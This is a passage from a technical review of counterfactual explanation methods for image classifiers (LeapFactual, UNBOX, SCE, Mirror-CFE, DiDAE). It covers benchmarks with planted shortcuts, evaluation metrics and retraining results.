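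An optional stage of LeapFactual pushes the image past the classifier's boundary, towards the true boundary between the classes. Cao and colleagues tried it on galaxy photographs with a weak classifier trained on a fifth of the data. A stronger classifier agreed with the target label for 47 percent of the ordinary counterfactuals, and for 82 percent after 25 extra steps. Adding the improved images to the training set raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 81.1 to 82.4 percent, while adding the ordinary ones lowered it to 79.7 percent. However, the ordinary images are better evidence for explaining the weak classifier, because they show what it classifies as a given type of galaxy, including its mistakes. The extra steps add features of real galaxies that it may not use.

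UNBOX needs no input images. A language model writes a short description, a text-to-image model draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of a chosen class. Two language-model agents then revise the description for up to 1,000 rounds, based on whether the probability is rising and how much further it needs to rise. UNBOX also generates images from individual words in the successful descriptions and keeps the five highest-scoring words. The classifier contributes only the scores, so the vocabulary and anything else that appears in an image come from the language and image models' training data. Carnemolla and colleagues found that water, waves or marine animals often triggered one classifier's "snorkel" class. If an image triggers the class without containing a snorkel, that is direct evidence that the classifier doesn't need one. Their examples also rely on heatmaps that require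 gradients and activations, which an outside auditor would not have.

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested UNBOX on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. It listed "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Retraining with these terms, which requires the training images, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 88.6 percent, from 62.6 percent with ordinary training. The terms describe the bias in the data well, but they are weaker evidence of what the classifier relies on. Another model produced them by describing high-scoring generated images, and a text-to-image model would probably draw ducks on water even if the classifier looked only at the bird.

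In the main comparison, the researchers measured how similar the five words were to the name of the class. UNBOX scored 0.64 for a convolutional network and 0.49 for a vision transformer. CLIP-Dissect, which needs weights and data, scored 0.77 and 0.27 respectively. Similarity to the class name doesn't measure faithfulness. If a classifier recognizes snorkels by the waves, a faithful description of it should be far from the word "snorkel". Carnemolla and colleagues make the same point about their lower scores. They also report that the search can fail when a classifier relies on something hard to put into words, such as the texture of the dense foliage behind howler monkeys.

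## Smooth Counterfactual Explorer: tests on classifiers with planted shortcuts

Sobieski and Biecek could count how many predictions their edits flipped, but they could not tell whether the edits showed the features the classifiers used, because nobody knew what those features were. One remedy is to plant a known shortcut in the training data and see whether an explanation finds it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) built such a test for methods that generate counterfactuals in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They also propose a method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), but the test is useful without it.

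### Three planted shortcuts

The simplest dataset, Square, consists of synthetic images of a small square on a plain background. The correct label depends only on whether the square is bright or dark. But in the training images, the background's brightness correlates with the square's, so a classifier can get most labels right from the background alone. The background is also easier to learn from, because it covers more pixels and never moves.

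The second dataset uses CelebA faces, which the classifier sorts into smiling and not smiling. The researchers added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner and made it correlate with smiling. They trained both a convolutional network and a vision transformer on these images. The third dataset is a selection of microscope images of tissue from Camelyon17. Every malignant sample comes from one hospital and every benign sample from another, and the two hospitals' images differ in color.

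A planted shortcut provides a known answer only if the classifier uses it, which nobody checked for the surgical markings in SynthDerm. Delzer and Bender did check this for classifiers trained on similar data, in which the shortcut matched the label 98 percent of the time. For Square, they generated images with every combination of foreground and background brightness and found that the output depended almost entirely on the background. On test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label, accuracy was 51.1 percent for Square, 51.3 percent for the tagged faces and 55.3 percent for Camelyon17, barely better than guessing.

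### The checks

The first check is simply the flip rate. The next four consider only the images whose prediction flipped.

The non-adversarial rate is

NA = N_both / N_flipped,

where N_both counts the edits that also flip a second network. Bender and colleagues train this network to reproduce the original classifier's outputs, starting from different random weights. An edit that exploits a quirk of one set of weights should fail on the copy. Adversarial changes sometimes carry over between networks, though, as Szegedy and colleagues found, and Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that a meaningless edit of this kind can score well.

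Testing edits on the copy doesn't distinguish the features the predictor uses from correlated ones either. For the predictor with logit 3x₁, an edit that moves x₁ and x₂ together flips the copy's prediction as reliably as one that moves x₁ alone.

The dominant rate comes closer to measuring faithfulness:

DR = R_actual / R_true.

R_true is how often the classifier's decisions follow the dominant feature, such as the background in Square, over its competitor. R_actual is how often that feature changes in the counterfactuals. If the classifier follows the background in 95 percent of decisions and the background changes in 95 percent of counterfactuals, their ratio is 1.

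Sparsity and diversity require an encoder e that measures meaningful properties of an image. Let Δ = e(x) − e(x̃) be the difference between the original and the counterfactual. Then

Sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|),

where the average leaves out the largest entry. For two counterfactuals of the same image,

Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂).

Sparsity can reveal mixed edits. In the two-feature example, an edit of (1, 0.9) has a sparsity of 0.1, while (1, 0) has a sparsity of 1. But if e measured 40 attributes and the other 38 stayed fixed, the mixed edit would score 0.98. Diversity can be high even when two edits rely on the same feature. The edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a diversity of 1, although x₁ alone changes the prediction in both. DISSECT's disentangler can have the same problem.

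The last check, gain, measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. The table shows what each check needs.

| Check | Access to the classifier | What the investigator must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Labels | Nothing further |
| Non-adversarial rate | Outputs on many images, to train the copy | Those images |
| Dominant rate | Labels | Knowledge of both competing features and a way to measure them |
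| Sparsity, diversity | Labels | An encoder for meaningful properties |
| Gain | Permission to retrain it | A reliable teacher and test images without the shortcut |

An outside auditor could therefore calculate the first two for almost any classifier, but could calculate the dominant rate only by already knowing which features the classifier relies on.

### Retraining on the counterfactuals

The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes:

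Gain = (Acc_after − Acc_before) / (1 − Acc_before).

Both accuracies are measured on test images in which the shortcut does not predict the label. For example, an improvement from 51.1 to 94.5 percent is a gain of 89 percent.

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) introduced the retraining procedure, counterfactual knowledge distillation, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) They examined a toxicology network that classifies follicles in rat ovaries as primordial or growing. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers around the egg. Heatmaps suggested that the network wasn't using this criterion but didn't reveal what it used instead. Counterfactuals for a classifier trained on the same follicles revealed that the shortcut was size. To turn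 a primordial follicle into a growing one, the generator just made it larger.

The procedure works as follows:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Ask a teacher whether the edited image still belongs to its original class.
3. If it does, add it to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose removing the tag from a smiling face changes the classifier's prediction to "not smiling". The teacher still labels the face as smiling, so the image goes into the training data as a smiling face without a tag, a combination that was rare there. In the benchmark, the teacher is an oracle, a network trained on data without the shortcut.

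This makes gain a fairly demanding test of one kind of mixing, because a method gets a high gain only by changing the shortcut without changing the feature that determines the true label. If an edit removes both the tag and the smile, the oracle's label changes too, and the image doesn't help weaken the shortcut. But gain doesn't fall when a method changes other irrelevant features along with the shortcut. If the background darkened every time the tag disappeared, the oracle's label would stay the same, and an investigator could draw the wrong conclusion about the background.

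A high gain also does not mean that a person would understand the pictures. In one of the 2023 experiments, the shortcut was a slight change in the brightness of the whole photograph. Retraining raised accuracy substantially, but Bender and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what changed in some of the image pairs.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) compared several teachers on Square in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. The oracle worked best, and a human also improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the improvement depends on the teacher's answers, not just on having more images.

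The teacher's answers can also be used to measure progress without knowing what the shortcut is. This measure, feedback accuracy, is the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher judges that the class really changed. In the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy tracked accuracy on images without the shortcut, while validation accuracy did not because the validation images also contained the shortcut.

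### How SCE searches

SCE starts from the original image and changes it in small steps until the classifier's prediction flips. At each step it adds noise to the image, lets a diffusion model remove the noise, and backpropagates the gradient of the classifier's output through the diffusion model. This suppresses changes that would make the image unlike the training data. ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster variant of DiME, also use a diffusion model to keep their edits realistic.

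Bender and colleagues argue that making counterfactuals realistic isn't enough, because a classifier's output can fluctuate erratically even among realistic images. A search may stop at one of these fluctuations or have no gradient to follow. SCE therefore takes its gradients from a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the classifier but respond more smoothly. The surrogate is trained partly on blends of two images, adversarially altered images and softened labels.

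After each step, SCE resets parts of the image to their original pixels, a technique called repainting, so that the final edit stays concentrated in a few places. ACE repaints only once, after the search ends, which can undo a necessary part of the edit.

When SCE generates a second counterfactual, it prevents changes to the features that the first one changed. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second must keep it and might remove the hat instead. If that also flips the prediction, the classifier must respond to something besides the bow tie. On a classifier for blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair color and another changed features associated with being male or female. This result is consistent with a shortcut, but the researchers had not planted one in this classifier, so they could not check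 the result against a known answer.

SCE may need less access to the classifier than competing methods. In the algorithm as Bender and colleagues write it, the gradients come from the investigator's surrogate, so the classifier only has to supply outputs for training the surrogate and checking whether the prediction has flipped. The surrogate resembles the proxy in Global Counterfactual Directions. However, Bender and colleagues do not test SCE on a classifier that returns only outputs.

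### Flip rates and useful flips

The table gives the results for the three convolutional classifiers with planted shortcuts. All values are percentages.

| Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Gain | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces | ACE | 34.0 | 37.8 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 3.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
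| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 8.3 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 30.9 |
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 9.3 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.4 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | −3.3 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 87.9 | 1.6 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 93.4 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5 | 7.0 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 55.0 | 18.6 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | −3.8 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 45.9 | 8.3 |
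| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 16.3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 8.2 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 33.6 |

On the tagged faces, DiME flips 88.5 percent of predictions, but only 12.4 percent of those flips carry over to the copy, or about 11 percent of all images. SCE's flips carry over for 94 percent of all images. On Camelyon17, DiME has the highest flip rate and SCE the lowest, yet retraining on DiME's counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse.

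DiME's dominant rate of zero on Square is the clearest failure in the table. The classifier relies on the background, and none of DiME's successful edits counted as changing it. ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate on Square means little, because it covers only the 3.4 percent of images whose prediction ACE flipped.

SCE's lead is narrower on some classifiers. On Camelyon17, 53 percent of all images had a flip that carried over, compared with 46.5 percent for FastDiME. The encoder for this dataset gives one score for tumor and one for hospital, so SCE's sparsity of 58 percent means that the smaller score change was, on average, 42 percent as large as the larger one. Even SCE's edits mixed tumor and hospital considerably. For the vision transformer on tagged faces, SCE's gain was 30.9 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for ACE. On an ordinary smile classifier with no planted shortcut, ACE had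 a higher flip rate (99 percent against 81) and a higher non-adversarial rate (98 percent against 92.6).

The way the non-adversarial rate is computed may also favor SCE. SCE searches for edits using one network trained to imitate the classifier, and the check uses another. Edits that work on one imitation probably tend to work on the other. Gain doesn't have this problem, and SCE ranked first on gain for every classifier with a planted shortcut.

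To see which parts of SCE matter, Bender and colleagues removed them one at a time on Square:

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Gain | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 93.4 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 32.8 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| No smoothing | 2.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
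| No repainting or pixel penalty | 100.0 | 68.7 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 |
| No locks | 98.0 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 |

Without smoothing, the search hardly ever succeeds. Removing the locks eliminates almost all the diversity but lowers the gain by only 3.5 points, which is unsurprising for a classifier with a single shortcut. Without repainting, nearly all the edits carry over to the copy, but the dominant rate is only 25.8 percent. The non-adversarial rate can therefore be high even when the pictures mostly emphasize the wrong feature.

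### How far the scores can be trusted

Some scores vary widely between experiments by the same group. FastDiME's gain on Square is −3.3 percent in the table, but in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies*, retraining on its counterfactuals raised accuracy from 51.1 to 88.1 percent, a gain of about 76 percent. On the tagged faces in that paper, ACE nearly matched SCE, with 79.4 percent to SCE's 79.6. DiME's gain on Square rose from 9 to 69 percent in a 2026 rerun by Bender and colleagues. SCE scored higher than all three methods in each case, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

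Planted shortcuts are also likely to be easier to find than natural ones. Bender and colleagues designed Square so that the background would be easier to learn from than the square, and the tag always appears in the same corner. Repainting suits both because it can restore one part of an image and leave another changed. But it can't separate two features that occupy the same pixels, such as skin tone and lighting in the dermatology audit. Hospital color and tissue structure also share pixels, which may be why SCE's gain was lowest on Camelyon17.

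The simulated user is also unrealistic. It is an oracle trained on data without the shortcut, and Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone with such data should just train the classifier on it. A human teacher doesn't need that data, but must be able to judge whether an edited image still belongs to its class. This is easy for a smile, but judging a tissue sample takes a pathologist, and the edited image may not correspond to any real tissue.

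### The reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender compared counterfactual knowledge distillation, with SCE as the generator, to four methods that remove a shortcut without generating images. One retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced sample, another gives more weight to the groups with the highest error, and two suppress a direction in the activations that corresponds to the shortcut. All four need labels showing which images contain the shortcut.

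The researchers deliberately made the task hard by limiting most of the datasets to 1,000 images for training and validation, with eight training examples for each of the rarest combinations of class and shortcut. They used two versions each of Square, the tagged faces, blond hair (where the shortcut was gender) and Camelyon17, and one version of the follicle images, whose shortcut occurs naturally.

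Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, on six of the nine datasets. Its lead was largest on one version of Square, where it reached 94.5 percent and the next best method reached 79.6 percent. On one version of the blond-hair task, it raised accuracy from 76.2 to 87.2 percent, while no other method exceeded 78.6 percent. On the follicles, it raised accuracy from 72.5 to 83.9 percent, closing 41 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy, compared with 89 percent on that version of Square. Retraining the last layer did nearly as well on the follicles, at 82.7 percent.

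The method failed on one version of Camelyon17. Accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals and found nothing obviously wrong. Some changed the cells, others changed the color, and the differences did not look like adversarial noise. Without a pathologist or a reference image, they could not tell whether the edits or the oracle's judgments were at fault. An auditor who used such images to explain a medical classifier would face the same difficulty, and would have no drop in test accuracy to show that something was wrong.

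The study is less independent than its title suggests. Sidney Bender is an author of both SCE and counterfactual knowledge distillation, and Ole Delzer is a coauthor of *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies*. On the five datasets that the two papers share, the accuracies after distillation are identical to the decimal, so they apparently come from the same runs. The study uses only one counterfactual generator, so it provides no new evidence on how SCE compares with ACE or DiME. The comparison with the other correction methods is not quite even, because they used shortcut labels while distillation used an oracle trained on unbiased data.

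The researchers tried to find the shortcuts automatically by grouping the classifiers' heatmaps, but this worked reliably only for Square. On Camelyon17, the groups reflected a black bar that covered part of some images from one hospital, and on the blond-hair task, they often reflected the color of the background. Nobody had planted either feature, so a classifier with one known shortcut may also use others. A benchmark that accepts only changes to gender would count a counterfactual that changes the background as a failure, even if it faithfully showed what the classifier uses.

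### Faithfulness inside the classifier

Chowdhury and colleagues define faithfulness without reference to any known feature of the image. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror inside the classifier. A typical network first turns an image into a list of numbers z, then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. The points where two classes tie form a flat boundary. If n is the direction perpendicular to it and δ is the signed distance of z from it, Mirror-CFE moves to

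z_k = z − 2k · δ · n.

At k = 0.5, z_k lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the reflection of z across the boundary, which swaps the two classes' scores. A generator then turns z_k into an image. The explanation counts as faithful here if the classifier maps that image back to nearly the same z_k and returns the intended probability.

Calculating z_k requires the final layer's weights and activations, and the generator also uses activations from earlier layers, so the method can't be used for black-box audits. Other generators can't be scored on the same measure because they have no intended z_k to compare with.

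Even with full access, this definition doesn't separate used features from correlated ones. For the predictor with logit 3x₁, the internal representation could be just x₁. A generator that changed x₂ every time it changed x₁ would still reproduce z_k perfectly, because x₂ doesn't affect the predictor. The check establishes that the image contains what the classifier was supposed to respond to, but not that every visible change affects the classifier's output. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on digits, clothing, blood cells and faces, without planted shortcuts, so their experiments can't show how often the generator changes features the predictor doesn't use.

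They also use a simpler test for adversarial edits, which needs only the classifier's labels. They blur the counterfactual slightly and check whether the new prediction survives. On handwritten digits, blurring reduced the share of counterfactuals classified as intended from 100 to 61 percent for one earlier GAN-based method and from 100 to 99 percent for Mirror-CFE. However, the test can miss what a viewer would notice. Chowdhury and colleagues looked at examples of Mirror-CFE's smallest successful edits and judged most of those for clothing, and the one for blood cells, to be adversarial, although 99 percent of such edits on both datasets had passed the blur test.

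## DiDAE: ranking a dictionary of directions by verified changes of decision

StylEx ranks a generator's coordinates by their effect on a classifier, but it needs a new generator for every classifier. Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), which Bender and colleagues presented in October 2026, reuse one generator for many classifiers. An investigator takes an existing list of directions, edits images along each one, and ranks the directions by how often the classifier's decision changes. The method needs the classifier's scores, but not its gradients, weights or activations.

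### A generator built on a frozen encoder

DiDAE starts from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data for many uses. For photographs this is usually CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image x into a representation z of 768 numbers. Bender and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and train only a diffusion decoder, which generates an image from z, whereas an ordinary diffusion autoencoder trains the encoder and decoder together.

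As in other diffusion autoencoders, a second code stores the remaining detail, and an edit changes only z. In most of the experiments, the second code includes the exact noise for each denoising step, so decoding without an edit reproduces the starting image almost perfectly. But this noise can contain so much of the image that changing z has little effect on the output. For the more varied photographs, DiDAE therefore amplifies the edit's effect.

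### Three kinds of dictionary

A dictionary is a set of directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1 in the space of representations. An image has a coefficient c_k for each direction, and together the coefficients approximately reproduce its representation:

z ≈ z̄ + Σ_k c_k v_k,

where z̄ is the average representation. An edit changes one coefficient from c_k to c_k′:

z′ = z + (c_k′ − c_k) v_k.

The first kind of dictionary, Procrustes, requires labels for attributes such as blond hair. Let Z contain the centered representations of the training images and S their labels, with one column per attribute. The method finds perpendicular directions Ω that minimize ‖ZΩ − S‖², so that each coefficient follows one attribute as closely as possible. The singular value decomposition (SVD) ZᵀS = UΣVᵀ gives the closed-form solution Ω = UVᵀ.

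The second kind needs no labels. It applies the SVD to Z itself, which gives the PCA directions.

The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns more directions than z has coordinates but describes each image with only a few of them. For photographs, DiDAE uses a public sparse autoencoder for CLIP with 6,144 directions.

The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose the representation is (x₁, x₂), with the correlation of 0.9 from earlier examples. The SVD returns the two diagonals. An edit along either diagonal changes both features, so it can flip a predictor that uses only x₁ without showing that x₂ is irrelevant. Procrustes with labels for both features returns the x₁ and x₂ axes, because ZᵀS is then proportional to the covariance matrix, for which U and V are equal, so UVᵀ is the identity. Labels can therefore separate even strongly correlated features,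 provided the encoder stores them in perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder may merge two features that nearly always occur together, because sharing one direction leaves more of its limited number for other features.

On the Square images, the SVD recovered the brightness of the square and of the background but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions, because variance alone cannot separate them.

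### Bounded edits and a linear stand-in

The researchers record the lowest and highest value of each coefficient across a set of validation images. An edit moves the coefficient to one of these bounds. They also tried moving it by a fixed multiple of its value, but small multiples barely changed the image and large ones made it unrealistic.

The bounds apply to each coefficient separately, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that nothing constrains the edited representation as a whole. Suppose an input has x₁ = 1 and the lowest x₂ in the validation data is −3. The edit sets x₂ to −3, about nine standard deviations below its average for inputs with x₁ = 1. This changes x₂ alone, which generators tend to avoid, but the decoder then has to draw a combination unlike any it was trained on.

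A linear stand-in for the classifier determines which bound to use:

P(z) = wᵀz + b.

Least squares fits it to the classifier's margin, the score for one class minus the score for the other. Changing a coefficient by δ changes P by δ·wᵀv_k, so the step that would bring the stand-in exactly to its decision boundary is

δ_k* = −P(z) / (wᵀv_k).

Fitting the stand-in takes seconds. The classifier and the dictionary can use different encoders. In the ImageNet experiments, the classifiers use features from DINOv3, another pretrained image encoder, while the dictionary uses CLIP.

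### Training the generator without the classifier

Keeping the classifier out of the generator's training saves a lot of computation. On Square, DiDAE produces 47.8 counterfactuals per second on one graphics card, compared with about 0.02 for SCE. Excluding the classifier also means that training doesn't reward hidden patterns that flip one particular classifier, like the one Chowdhury and colleagues' generator learned. The decoder could still accidentally introduce an artifact that affects the classifier.

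The drawback is that the generator may be unable to show what the classifier uses, as the ordinary GAN was in StylEx's retinal experiment. DiDAE can miss a feature because the encoder doesn't record it, the dictionary has no direction for it, or the decoder can't draw it. For example, if CLIP's representation omitted a small tag in the corner of a photograph, the tag would be in the second code, which no edit changes. The ranking would miss the tag even if the classifier relied on nothing else.

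DiDAE reduces this risk by using an encoder suited to each type of image. For tissue samples, it uses one pretrained on pathology images. For the synthetic datasets, it trains one on the factors that generated the images, so the representation is certain to contain them. An auditor examining an unfamiliar classifier would not have that assurance.

### The ranking funnel

To rank a large dictionary, Bender and colleagues fit the stand-in with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. It minimizes

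(1/N) Σ_i ( Σ_k β_k a_ik + b − y_i )² + λ Σ_k |β_k|,

where a_ik measures how far image i's centered representation extends along direction k, y_i is the classifier's margin on that image, and a larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights β_k. The stand-in's weight vector is then w = Σ_k β_k v_k. Only directions with a nonzero β_k become candidates. Each candidate then goes through three tests on each image:

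1. **Latent flip.** The edit is large enough to change the stand-in's decision: |c_k′ − c_k| ≥ |δ_k*|. If it isn't, the method skips this image.
2. **Ambient flip.** The decoder draws the edited image x̃, and the real classifier changes its decision: f(x̃) ≠ f(x).
3. **Verified flip.** The encoder processes x̃ again, and the new coefficient c̃_k has moved in the requested direction: sign(c̃_k − c_k) = sign(c_k′ − c_k).

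For example, suppose P(z) = 2 and wᵀv_k = 0.5, so reaching the boundary takes a step of −4 along v_k. If the coefficient is 5 and its lower bound is 0, the edit can lower it by 5, and the image passes the first test. If the coefficient is 3 instead, the edit can lower the stand-in's score only to 0.5, so the method doesn't decode the image. The final ranking counts verified changes of decision.

The second test can correct errors in the stand-in caused by correlations. For the predictor with logit 3x₁, the lasso gives x₂ a weight of zero if the dictionary has directions for both features. If the dictionary has a direction for x₂ but none for x₁, ordinary regression gives x₂ a weight of 2.7, because x₂ is then the best available guide to the logit. Edits to x₂ would flip the stand-in's decision on many inputs but leave the real predictor's decision unchanged, as long as the decoder changed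 only x₂.

### Fireboats and lifeboats

The fireboat experiment shows how much the funnel can change a ranking. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reported that ImageNet classifiers associate jets of water with fireboats and so mistake many fountains for fireboats. A classifier that only had to separate fireboats from lifeboats was at least 99.6 percent accurate, which left almost nothing to repair. The researchers therefore strengthened the shortcut by keeping only training images of fireboats for which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and lifeboats for which it was inactive.

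The stand-in predicted that editing the water jet would flip the decision on 444 images. The real classifier changed its decision on 109 of the decoded images, and re-encoding confirmed the intended change in 92 of those. The water jet ranked first. The stand-in predicted the second most flips, 309, for a direction that an automatic naming tool had labeled "hertfordshire", but only 4 of them were verified.

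The edits may have failed because the decoder didn't render the change or because the classifier didn't respond to it. The drop from 309 to 4 doesn't distinguish these cases, but the third test could help if it were also applied to images whose prediction didn't flip. If a coefficient moves as intended and the score stays the same, that is evidence that the classifier doesn't use the feature.

This test of the ranking was also fairly easy. The researchers selected the training images with the same direction that the ranking had to recover, so a matching direction was certain to exist, whereas a natural shortcut might not have one. They describe the result as a check of the ranking, not a discovery.

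### Other cues and the effect of repair

The researchers ranked directions for three more classifiers. In Sparse Numbers, each synthetic image shows about four numbers from a set of 1,000 three-digit numbers. The class depends on 128, and the planted shortcut is 713. The directions for these two numbers ranked highest, and no other direction had a verified flip.

The NICO++ task is to distinguish crocodiles from lizards, and the shortcut is the natural background. Here the researchers lowered one coefficient while raising another, because a single coefficient often can't move far enough to flip the decision. Two pairs of directions that changed the animal ranked above three pairs that changed the background. One background edit replaced rocks with grass behind an unchanged lizard.

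The last classifier distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no planted shortcut.

After each ranking, a teacher decided which directions were spurious, and counterfactual knowledge distillation retrained the classifier on edits along the spurious ones. The accuracies below are averages over the combinations of class and shortcut.

| Classifier | Shortcut and its rank | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
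|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Numbers | 713, in the top two | 74% | 87% | 48.7% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Background, below the animal | 57% | 64% | 16.3% |
| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet, first | 95.5% | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Freight or passenger car | Rail tracks, second | 96.4% | 97.2% | 21.6% |

For fireboats, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 percent on photographs without a water jet, but only from 98.8 to 99.3 percent on photographs with one. One would expect this difference if the original classifier had relied on the jet.

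The teacher can label a whole direction at once instead of each edited image, which saves a lot of work. On Square, the gain was almost the same, at 80.1 percent compared with 79.2 percent for image-by-image feedback. On the blond-hair classifier, whose shortcut is gender, labeling whole directions reduced the gain from 32.7 to 20.9 percent because the directions separated the two features less cleanly.

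### The rail-tracks shortcut

The freight-car classifier is the most interesting case because nobody knew the answer in advance. Only four directions had any verified flips. The first, which the naming tool called "bin", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the decision. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. *Spurious Features Everywhere* had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but Bender and colleagues describe the tracks as a new finding. Choosing the direction most active in these photographs would have returned "trains", which doesn't help explain how the classifier distinguishes the two types of car.

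In the edited images, "tracks" means a central view down a receding track, often with no car in it, rather than rails in general. The classifier labels this empty track a freight car, so it can assign that label when no freight car is present. However, it has only two labels, and neither is right for an empty track.

It is less clear that the predictor relies on the rails. The researchers note that the edits often recompose the whole scene instead of adding rails to it. The viewpoint and surroundings change, and the passenger car may disappear. Any of these changes could have flipped the decision. Photographs of the same cars from different angles, with and without visible track, would help separate these effects.

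The repair provides little additional evidence. Before retraining, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would raise the four-group average by 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the reported improvement.

The researchers suggest that such edits are harder on ImageNet because its photographs contain many different kinds of scene, so a straight step between classes may force the decoder to jump from one kind to another. They have not tested this explanation.

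### What a verified flip confirms

The third test checks only whether one coefficient moved in the right direction, not how far it moved or whether anything else changed. Suppose the decoder also changes x₁ whenever an edit changes x₂. The predictor with logit 3x₁ flips because of x₁, re-encoding confirms that x₂ moved, and x₂ gets a verified flip although the predictor ignores it. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that verification confirms only that the intended coefficient moved.

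When they inspected the dictionary for Sparse Numbers, they applied a stricter test, keeping an edited image only if re-encoding showed that the chosen direction and no other had switched off. The ranking could similarly report how much every other coefficient changed. This would require no further queries to the classifier, because the method has already re-encoded the image. Directions in a sparse dictionary overlap, so some side effects would be unavoidable and the investigator would have to set a tolerance. The test would also miss changes that the encoder doesn't record.

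The ranking can also leave out features that the classifier uses. It counts only flips, so it ignores an edit that lowers the score without changing the label. This effect appeared in the experiments on the blond-hair classifier, which relied about equally on hair color and gender. When an edit changed one feature, the other still supported the original class, and the decision flipped only about half the time. Ranking directions by the change in score would credit both features.

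A feature spread over many directions is also a problem, because a single edit may not flip the decision. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that blurring the image regions associated with selected sparse features weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. But suppressing those features in the classifier's internal representation had much smaller effects and did not change its final predictions. Similarly, when Bender and colleagues repaired a linear classifier for blond hair by deleting the gender direction from CLIP's representation, the gain was 22.6 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for retraining on counterfactuals. They conclude that foundation models store the same concept in several redundant directions.

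The results also depend on whether a person can interpret the directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders for a smaller version of CLIP with randomly initialized ones. The trained features corresponded to clearer concepts at some layers, but at others many remained ambiguous and were not always easy to distinguish from the random ones. A direction without a clear meaning can still pass all three tests in DiDAE. The investigator then knows that moving along it changes the decision, but can't say what the classifier is using.

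### The benchmark rerun

Bender and colleagues also repeated much of the SCE benchmark. All values in the table are percentages. "Transferred" is the share of all images whose prediction flipped in both the classifier and a separately trained copy. The single-direction method edits the code of an ordinary diffusion autoencoder. The gain includes the standard deviation where they repeated the whole experiment four times.

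| Method | Square: transferred | Square: gain | Blond hair: transferred | Blond hair: gain | Camelyon17: transferred | Camelyon17: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 53.6 | 5.0 ± 13.8 | 41.8 | 12.5 ± 22.2 |
| DiME | 8.0 | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 49.5 | −3.9 |
| ACE | 1.2 | 38.8 ± 38.8 | 25.0 | 7.1 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 8.4 | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 34.6 | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
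| SCE | 92.1 | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 96.5 | 23.4 | 43.0 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 58.9 | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |

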